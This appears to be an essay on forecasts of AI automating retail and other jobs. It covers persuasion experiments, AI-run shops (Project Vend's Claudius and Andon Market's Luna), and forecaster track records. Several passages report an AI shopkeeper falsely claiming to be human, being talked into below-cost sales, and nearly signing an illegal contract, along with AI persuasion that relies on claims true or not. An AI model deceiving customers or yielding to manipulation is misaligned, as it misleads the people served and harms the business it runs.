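| Returns and difficult customers | Simple requests, but AI still gives in too easily to people who set out to trick it |

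Dealing with people is the most important part of retail selling. Virginia Career VIEW's *Retail Salespersons*, a state careers page, gives its highest activity scores to working directly with the public (92.75%) and selling or influencing others (85%). That should favour language models, but they can't do the job's physical tasks, such as fetching shoes from the stockroom.

Some of the most visible automation in shops affects workers other than salespeople. My Next Move's *Retail Salespersons*, another government careers page, lists shelf stockers and sales supervisors as separate occupations, and official statistics also count cashiers separately. Self-checkout therefore mostly replaces cashiers' work, and an AI that orders goods and plans shifts replaces a supervisor's work.

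### Can AI persuade customers?

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and rated it again. Some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion.

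| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |

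The debaters had also chosen the topics, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. By a slightly different calculation, the coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

The fourth experiment is closer to selling because participants could give away real money. They received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, an increase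 more than three times as large.

Much of the AI's advantage in the debates seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Speaking aloud would remove most of this advantage. At 150 words a minute, a machine needs about two minutes to say 294 words, and a person can say 54 words in about 22 seconds. Few customers want a two-minute answer about a simple product. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested.

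Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A shop that falsely sells a coat as waterproof will have it returned. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

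Experiments with real sales have had more mixed results. The best-known one, reported in 2019 by the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues, involved sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of an Asian financial company. When customers didn't know they were talking to a bot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the bot told them at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%.

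That penalty may be smaller now that people are used to chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though reading a labelled message isn't the same as buying from a machine. In any case, the forecast isn't wrong if customers refuse to buy from an equally good machine only because it is a machine.

Language models have also raised sales online. Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues ran randomised trials of several uses of them on a large shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. The most successful, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, raised sales by about 16%. But the trials compared the chatbot with the platform's previous service, so they don't show that it would outsell an attentive salesperson.

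### Telephone banking, two years after its date

Telephone banking is the closest we have to a completed test of the retail forecast. Like retail selling, it involves advice, unusual requests and unhappy customers, but it requires no physical work. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could provide the service as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". Their examples were ordering a replacement card and explaining part of the bank's website. The 31 people who answered put this 8.2 years away, in 2024.

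A current language model can talk a customer through either of these, but companies that replaced staff with AI have had mixed results. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that managers had to help answer them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

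In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. A year later its chief executive said that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant for most routine requests.

Unusual requests explain part of the difficulty, because they can take staff much longer than routine ones. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 calls and a bot settles 800 of them. If the other 200 are harder and each takes a person three times as long as the average call, the staff still have 600 calls' worth of work. Their workload has fallen by 40%, not 80%.

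Two years after the predicted date, the fairest verdict is still that AI hasn't been shown to meet the 2016 standard. The two companies' retreats don't prove that it can't, because they may have bought weak systems and a leading laboratory might have built a better one. But lack of effort is a poor explanation for the missing evidence, since banks spend a great deal on call centres and would gladly pay for a machine as good as their staff. If AI hasn't clearly mastered a job that consists entirely of talking, 2031 looks ambitious for retail selling, which also involves physical work.

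### An AI shopkeeper in an office

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether AI can run a small shop. It worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the two companies put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a fridge and shelves in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of Claudius's instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid going bankrupt. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

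Claudius, the AI agent Anthropic used to run a small shop, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

For the second phase, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also now collect payment before ordering items. Weekly losses largely stopped, and the business expanded to New York and London.

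One of the most effective changes, and the simplest, was that Anthropic made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius had tended to offer a low price and an optimistic delivery date as soon as somebody asked for a product. After the change, prices went up and waits got longer, but the offers became realistic.

A second AI agent, acting as Claudius's chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

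Claudius also remained easy to fool. An employee stopped it just before it agreed to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. After someone reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing another machine in their newsroom persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

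Every shop has some customers who lie about when they bought something or what price another employee promised them. Most would put less effort into tricking an AI than Claudius's customers did, but they would soon share a trick that worked. A salesperson has to be friendly and still refuse some requests. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes come from training models to be helpful, which made Claudius behave like a friend instead of a business.

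### A real shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. The company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and told an AI agent called Luna to build a profitable business with it, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna, which also runs on Claude, chose the products, set the prices, hired staff and planned their shifts. Customers could pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they wanted to buy, and Luna set up the payment on a nearby tablet.

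The shop had problems from the beginning. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, so the shop closed for three days. A *New York Times* report, carried by The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), describes a seemingly random selection of goods with no price tags and far too many candles.

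Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. After about five months the shop had taken roughly $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales averaged around $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

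Reports differ on the size of the loss. LobsterBlog, a newsletter, gives the remaining balance as $61,186, which implies a loss of about $39,000. Entrepreneur says the shop was "down $62,000", perhaps confusing the money left with the money lost.

The shop probably lost more than $39,000. If it took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $39,000, it spent about $59,000. Five months of rent and the AI bill would come to $57,500, which leaves about $1,500 for wages, furniture and stock. Andon Labs, which legally employs the staff, presumably paid some of these costs separately.

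Some of Luna's decisions surely hurt sales. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's September visit as "No Customers, Nothing Useful". But a person with no retail experience might also have failed with a new shop at that rent, and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

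Luna also lost track of the rules it had written for its staff, and told employees not to worry on all 27 occasions when they were late. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to LobsterBlog, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and chose dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs made clear that this was the desired outcome.

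The division of work in the shop matters more for the retail forecast than the shop's losses. Luna does a manager's job and some of the selling, while people do most of what a shop assistant does. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. Kaia Rivera, an employee, also opens the shop and watches for thieves. She told the *New York Times* that an AI boss without any humans "wouldn't work from what I'm seeing".

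*On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's name, describes people as far better at serving customers in person than Luna had expected. An AI's opinion of its own abilities is weak evidence, but this one matches what visitors saw.

### Shelves, tills and shops without cashiers

Robots have done best in shops where the objects are rigid and the task hardly varies. In Japan, robots from Telexistence refill drinks fridges in FamilyMart convenience stores, and a person takes over by remote control when one gets stuck. Clothes are much harder to handle than bottles and cans, and no robot has yet shown in a fair test that it can fold laundry like shop staff, a skill the 2016 respondents expected robots to have by 2022.

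Walmart tried a simpler use of robots, having them scan the shelves in about 500 of its American stores for missing products and wrong prices. People still had to restock the shelves. Walmart ended the project in 2020, reportedly because it had found simpler methods that worked about as well. Cost is a common problem for shop robots because shop work is not highly paid.

Amazon was more ambitious and opened shops without tills, where cameras and sensors recorded what customers took and the system charged them after they left. It began to remove this technology from its larger Fresh supermarkets in the United States in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced that it would close all its Fresh and Go shops. It still sells the system to other businesses, such as stadiums and airports, where customers are in a hurry and buy only a few things. Even when the system worked, it replaced only the cashiers,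 and people still stocked the shelves.

Self-checkout has lasted much longer, but it is only partly automated. The machine adds up the prices and takes the money, while the customer does the scanning and packing that an employee used to do. An assistant still has to check ages, remove security tags and help when the scale registers an unexpected item. In 2023 the British supermarket chain Booths took self-checkouts out of nearly all its shops because customers disliked them.

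### Why job figures don't settle the question

The number of retail salespeople in the United States has fallen since the survey, from about 4.5 million in May 2016 to about 3.7 million in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of this drop came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so language models can't have caused it. Online shopping and the pandemic are much more likely reasons.

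Projections for retail jobs can sound good or bad depending on which number people choose. CareerFitter's *Retail Sales Worker*, a careers guide, projects a decline in employment but about 563,000 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. My Next Move calls the outlook for retail salespeople "Bright" and says new opportunities are very likely. Both can be right because an occupation that so many people leave can shrink and still hire constantly.

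Even a reliable trend in jobs would not show whether machines can do the work. If a shoe shop closes because its customers now buy online, its assistants lose their jobs without any machine having learned to measure a child's feet. Employment could also hold up after machines became able to do the job, because physical shops may, as CareerFitter suggests, put more emphasis on personal service to compete with websites.

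Online shopping makes it harder to say what a salesperson's job is. If it is to get suitable products to people who want them, a website with a good AI adviser already does much of it, while warehouse workers and drivers do the physical part. Serving customers in a shop, however, would require a robot. The 2016 respondents may have had either job in mind.

### Is 2031 too late or too early?

The best argument that the forecast of 2031 is too late starts with how badly the respondents underestimated language models. The same model that writes essays and code can now advise a customer, take an order and arrange a refund.

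Shops could also change to suit machines. A shop might keep its goods in an automated storeroom behind the wall, as some pharmacies already do, and let customers discuss what they want with an AI on a screen. For phones, medicines and electrical goods, this could be better and cheaper than human staff within a few years. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 92% probability that the job of retail salesperson could be automated.

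But a shop that sells only boxed goods avoids the hardest parts of the job. A clothing assistant has to judge whether a jacket fits, find another size, notice make-up on the collar of a returned dress and put discarded shirts back on hangers. Robots would need to do all this safely around children and pushchairs, for less than a shop assistant's wages. Retail salespeople also sell cars and wedding dresses, where one bad recommendation can cost the buyer thousands of dollars.

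By the end of 2031, about five years from now, AI will probably be good enough at talking to customers, and models may also have learned to resist the tricks that worked on Claudius. AI is much less likely to be able to do the physical work by then, so 2031 looks too early for the occupation as a whole. The researchers seemed to think so too when they gave later dates in 2022 and 2023. Faster progress in robotics could change this quickly, since a robot that could fold and sort clothes at a shop's pace would remove the biggest obstacle.

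A convincing test would use two similar clothing shops for several months, one with ordinary staff and one with only machines. The organisers would compare sales, returns, thefts, complaints and the full cost of each shop, including any engineers who step in when a robot fails.

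## Have other forecasters done better?

Some forecasters have predicted AI's test scores a year ahead fairly well, but none has shown skill at predicting when a whole occupation will be automated. A well-known 2013 Oxford study ranked jobs in much the same order as the researchers surveyed in 2016 and, like them, underestimated what machines would do with language. People with excellent records in general forecasting predicted AI progress less accurately than specialists did, and both groups underestimated it.

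### A probability for every job

Three years before the survey, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They began with 70 jobs, choosing only those they felt most confident about. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the official list of tasks for each job and labelled it 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task, given plenty of data, and 0 if it couldn't.

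For the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Its inputs were nine characteristics of each job from the US government's O*NET database. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often people work in cramped spaces), two concerned creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concerned dealing with people (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). Frey and Osborne considered these the main obstacles to automation.

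The classifier gave each job a score, f, that was similar for jobs with similar ratings. It then turned the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2.4 gives about 92%, and a score of −5.5 gives about 0.4%.

To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the 70 labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the rest. They did this 100 times. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This shows only that the classifier had learned the researchers' opinions. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that no one can judge whether those opinions were right until computers have taken over the job.

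The table compares their probabilities with the dates from the 2016 survey.

| Occupation | Probability in 2013 | Nearest date in the 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salespeople | 92% | 2031 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 2027 |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 2024, for amateur-level translation |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 2049, for a bestseller |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.42% | 2053 |

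The two orders are similar, with retail and truck driving early and writing and surgery last. Translation comes earlier in the survey, at least partly because the survey's standard for it was so low. The agreement is weak evidence that either order is right, because both rest on opinions that machine-learning researchers gave within a few years of each other.

The figure for surgeons is also less informative than its two decimal places suggest. Frey and Osborne had labelled "physicians and surgeons", a single category, as not automatable (0), so the classifier's estimate mostly reproduced their own judgement. Its estimates could differ from the labels, as with waiters, who were also labelled 0 but came out at 94%. Retail salespeople had no label, but cashiers were labelled automatable (1). Technical writers, also labelled 1, came out at 89%, far above other writers.

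### What the study predicted

Frey and Osborne classed jobs with a probability of automation above 70% as high-risk. These made up 47% of American employment, and they described them as potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Two decades would end around 2033, so the forecast has some years left.

Like the 2016 survey, Frey and Osborne's study was about what machines could do. It didn't forecast how many jobs would disappear, and Frey and Osborne expected wages, regulation and public resistance to affect the pace of change. Critics have still declared the study wrong. Verso Books' *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* points out that the mass unemployment many commentators expected hadn't arrived by 2020.

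A more specific claim in Frey and Osborne's introduction is a better test. They wrote that truck driving and legal writing would soon be automated but persuasion would not. By 2026 AI had beaten elite debaters at persuading people in text conversations, and no machine could do a truck driver's whole job. Frey and Osborne had thought that even text conversation was very hard for a computer, because people rely on so much unstated common sense. Language models learned enough of that common sense from their training data to hold such conversations.

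### The objection that jobs are bundles of tasks

People with the same job title often do different things, and a machine that can do some of those things hasn't automated the job. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, made this their main criticism of the Oxford study. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described what they did at work. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American workers, estimated how tasks, education and other characteristics affected the probability, and calculated a probability for each person. They found that 9% of American workers had a probability of automation above 70%, compared with 47% in the original study.

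Retail selling, for example, had a high probability of automation in the Oxford study, but only 4% of retail salespeople did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

Much of the drop from 47% to 9% comes from counting only workers whose probability of automation is above 70%, rather than from disagreement about what machines can do. Suppose an occupation has a probability of 75% and employs 100 people. Frey and Osborne would count all 100 as high-risk. If individual probabilities instead ranged evenly from 50% to 80%, the average would fall only to 65%, but just a third of the workers would count as high-risk.

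Arntz and colleagues also used Frey and Osborne's probabilities as their starting point, so any error Frey and Osborne made about persuasion carried over into the new figures. Arntz and colleagues found lower probabilities of automation for people who spend more time influencing others, which looks less reassuring now that language models are good at it.

In their 2024 reassessment, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne object to counting tasks at all, because engineers rarely automate a job by building a machine that copies the worker. Lamplighters, for example, were no longer needed once cities installed electric lights controlled from substations, though nobody had built a robot to carry a ladder from one gas lamp to the next. A list of a lamplighter's tasks would have made the job look safe.

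Both sides have a point, but neither gives a date. We can learn from a job's tasks what a machine would have to do if the job stayed the same, but not how soon somebody will find a way to rearrange the work.

### A second attempt, ten years later

In their reassessment, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI had overcome some of the obstacles they described in 2013. They now thought AI could do many social tasks that people perform at a distance, and they expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. They still considered jobs safer if the work depended on trust built in person or on handling objects in unpredictable surroundings.

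They also thought AI could recombine existing ideas but not make conceptual leaps. It might write another Batman plot, but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. Even the Batman plot would probably be dull and full of holes without human help. Many bestsellers are closer to Batman, so this view is more optimistic about AI than the 3.8% they had given writers in 2013.

The new forecast already looks too cautious in one respect. Frey and Osborne wrote that the current kind of language model might not get much better than the models of 2023. They doubted that developers could find much more training data or would keep increasing their spending on computing so quickly. Two years later, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had allowed for "major breakthroughs", which arguably include newer ways of training models to reason, but such a broad exception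 makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments, mostly about politics and world events. They usually aren't specialists in the subjects they forecast, but they are good at weighing evidence and stating probabilities. If forecasting is a general skill, they should make accurate predictions about AI too.

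The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions.

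| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, but the specialists gave the actual results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters may have relied on their usually helpful habit of assuming that dramatic change is unlikely. But as with many of the 2016 tasks, the same improvements in language models determined the outcomes of all four questions.

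The specialists had an advantage on AI, but across all 38 of the institute's questions they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Those two methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

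Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. This supports the 2016 survey's practice of combining many opinions. But on AI, nearly everyone in the tournament erred in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel out.

The institute also found no meaningful correlation between how accurate people were about the near future and their views about disasters by 2100. So a forecaster with an outstanding record on questions about 2024 and 2025 may have no special insight into what happens decades later.

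### Predicting next year's scores

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems, give forecasters something definite to predict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The newsletter AI Digest recruited most of them through its readers and followers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI than the academics in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

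| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

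These forecasts were good. The median was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. People who had expected a higher score on the software repair benchmark reasonably argued that companies were training their models to do well on it. Faults in the test may explain part of the shortfall, since an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found that faulty checks rejected correct answers in at least 16% of the problems.

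The same people could predict test scores a year ahead, but they did much worse on money. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI calculates that even a current one would probably have led them to about $19 billion at most. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

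Epoch AI compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This is surprising only if the two groups disagree mainly about benchmark scores. Someone can expect very high scores and still think that HLMI is decades away, because a benchmark in AI research has a clear problem and quick feedback, while a researcher has to choose the problem and work with millions of lines of other people's code. Epoch AI gives the example of forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how informative benchmarks are. Next year's scores can't settle that disagreement, so they can't show whose date for HLMI is better.

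### A panel of experts that falls behind

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same panel answers questions for three years, the institute can see how individuals change their minds.

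Early results again suggest that experts underestimate how fast AI will improve. In the panel's first few months, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would more or less master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest section, and Epoch AI declared that section saturated, meaning it had become so easy for the best models that it could no longer distinguish between them. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results had made the panel's median expert look much too pessimistic about AI's progress.

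The panel's different professions gave similar answers. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry weren't noticeably more optimistic. This suggests the 2016 survey would have produced similar dates if it had asked economists, though the panel, like the survey, didn't include surgeons or shop managers. The public usually expected less progress than the experts did.

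### Forecasters who grade themselves

A few people publish predictions with specific dates under their own names and later check how accurate they were. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the best-known sceptic among them. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel. He has reviewed it every New Year's Day since and plans to continue until 2050.

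Brooks predicts that an event will happen "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He keeps the original wording, adds comments on what has happened, and judges for himself whether he was accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody was already working on it. He counts this as correct because ChatGPT and similar systems became famous in 2023 and are based on research published in 2017. A stricter judge might object that these systems are a kind of deep learning. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028. Both predictions still look sound in late 2026.

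His rules favour a sceptic, though, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every item would have a nearly perfect record today. Brooks takes more of a risk when he adds a "by" date, because the prediction then also fails if the event comes late.

One of the more optimistic forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander (who graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys) and two others. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then greatly exceed human abilities. In early 2026 members of the team graded its predictions for 2025. Using the predictions with numbers, they found that AI had progressed about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

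Epoch AI's figures allow a partial outside check of *AI 2027*, though the team behind that scenario also helped with the review. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was still only 80.9%. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, which the best system passed a few months late, by the end of the year.

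At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after about 46 months (30 / 0.65), in early 2029 instead of late 2027. That would be a small error by the standards of the 2016 survey. But the results for 2025 are a poor test of the scenario's boldest claims, which are about what happens after AI starts to speed up its own development. The percentage also depends on some judgment, since the team had to decide which numbers to include and how to combine them.

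Neither Brooks nor the *AI 2027* team used independent judges. They do better than most commentators because they keep their old predictions public and readers can check the verdicts. But forecasters who know what they meant by a vague prediction tend to judge it generously.

### Why there is no league table

These forecasters are hard to rank because they answered different questions. In 2022, the surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2027, which was a good forecast. That same year, specialists in the tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Although the surveyed researchers seem to have done much better, one person could sensibly have held both views, because the contests differ and the tournament's deadline was about two years earlier.

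How far ahead people forecast matters just as much. Participants in Epoch AI's review forecast one year ahead and could start from a recent score, while the 2016 respondents had to forecast decades ahead and, for most of their tasks, had no score to extrapolate from. A group that forecasts well one year ahead would probably do far worse 30 years ahead.

The scoring methods also differ. Levermore gave the 2016 survey a Brier score, the institute compared tournament participants with each other, Epoch AI measured the distance from a median, and Brooks judges his own predictions. These results can't be converted to a common scale without the underlying probabilities, and Brooks didn't state any.

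### Can anyone date the automation of a job?

None of these groups has shown that it can do better. Frey and Osborne gave probabilities for only a loosely defined period. The tournament's resolved AI questions and the benchmark forecasts weren't about occupations. Brooks comes closest with his prediction of how many cities would have driverless taxis, but that number depends on investment and regulation as well as on what the cars can do. A similar forecast from the institute's panel can't be checked until 2030. Its median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by then, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024.

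The records suggest that optimists have done better on mathematics and other work on a screen, and sceptics such as Brooks have done better on robots. A shop assistant or a surgeon needs both kinds of ability, so a forecaster has to judge correctly how physical skills will improve, which is the slower kind of progress and one that benchmarks do little to predict.

The 2016 survey also named too few occupations, only four, to reveal skill. Even if the years it gave for a 50% chance of automation were exactly right and the four outcomes were independent, all four jobs would remain unautomated past those years one time in 16 (0.5⁴). Even this weak test can't be completed until around the end of the century or later, when the date for AI researcher falls.
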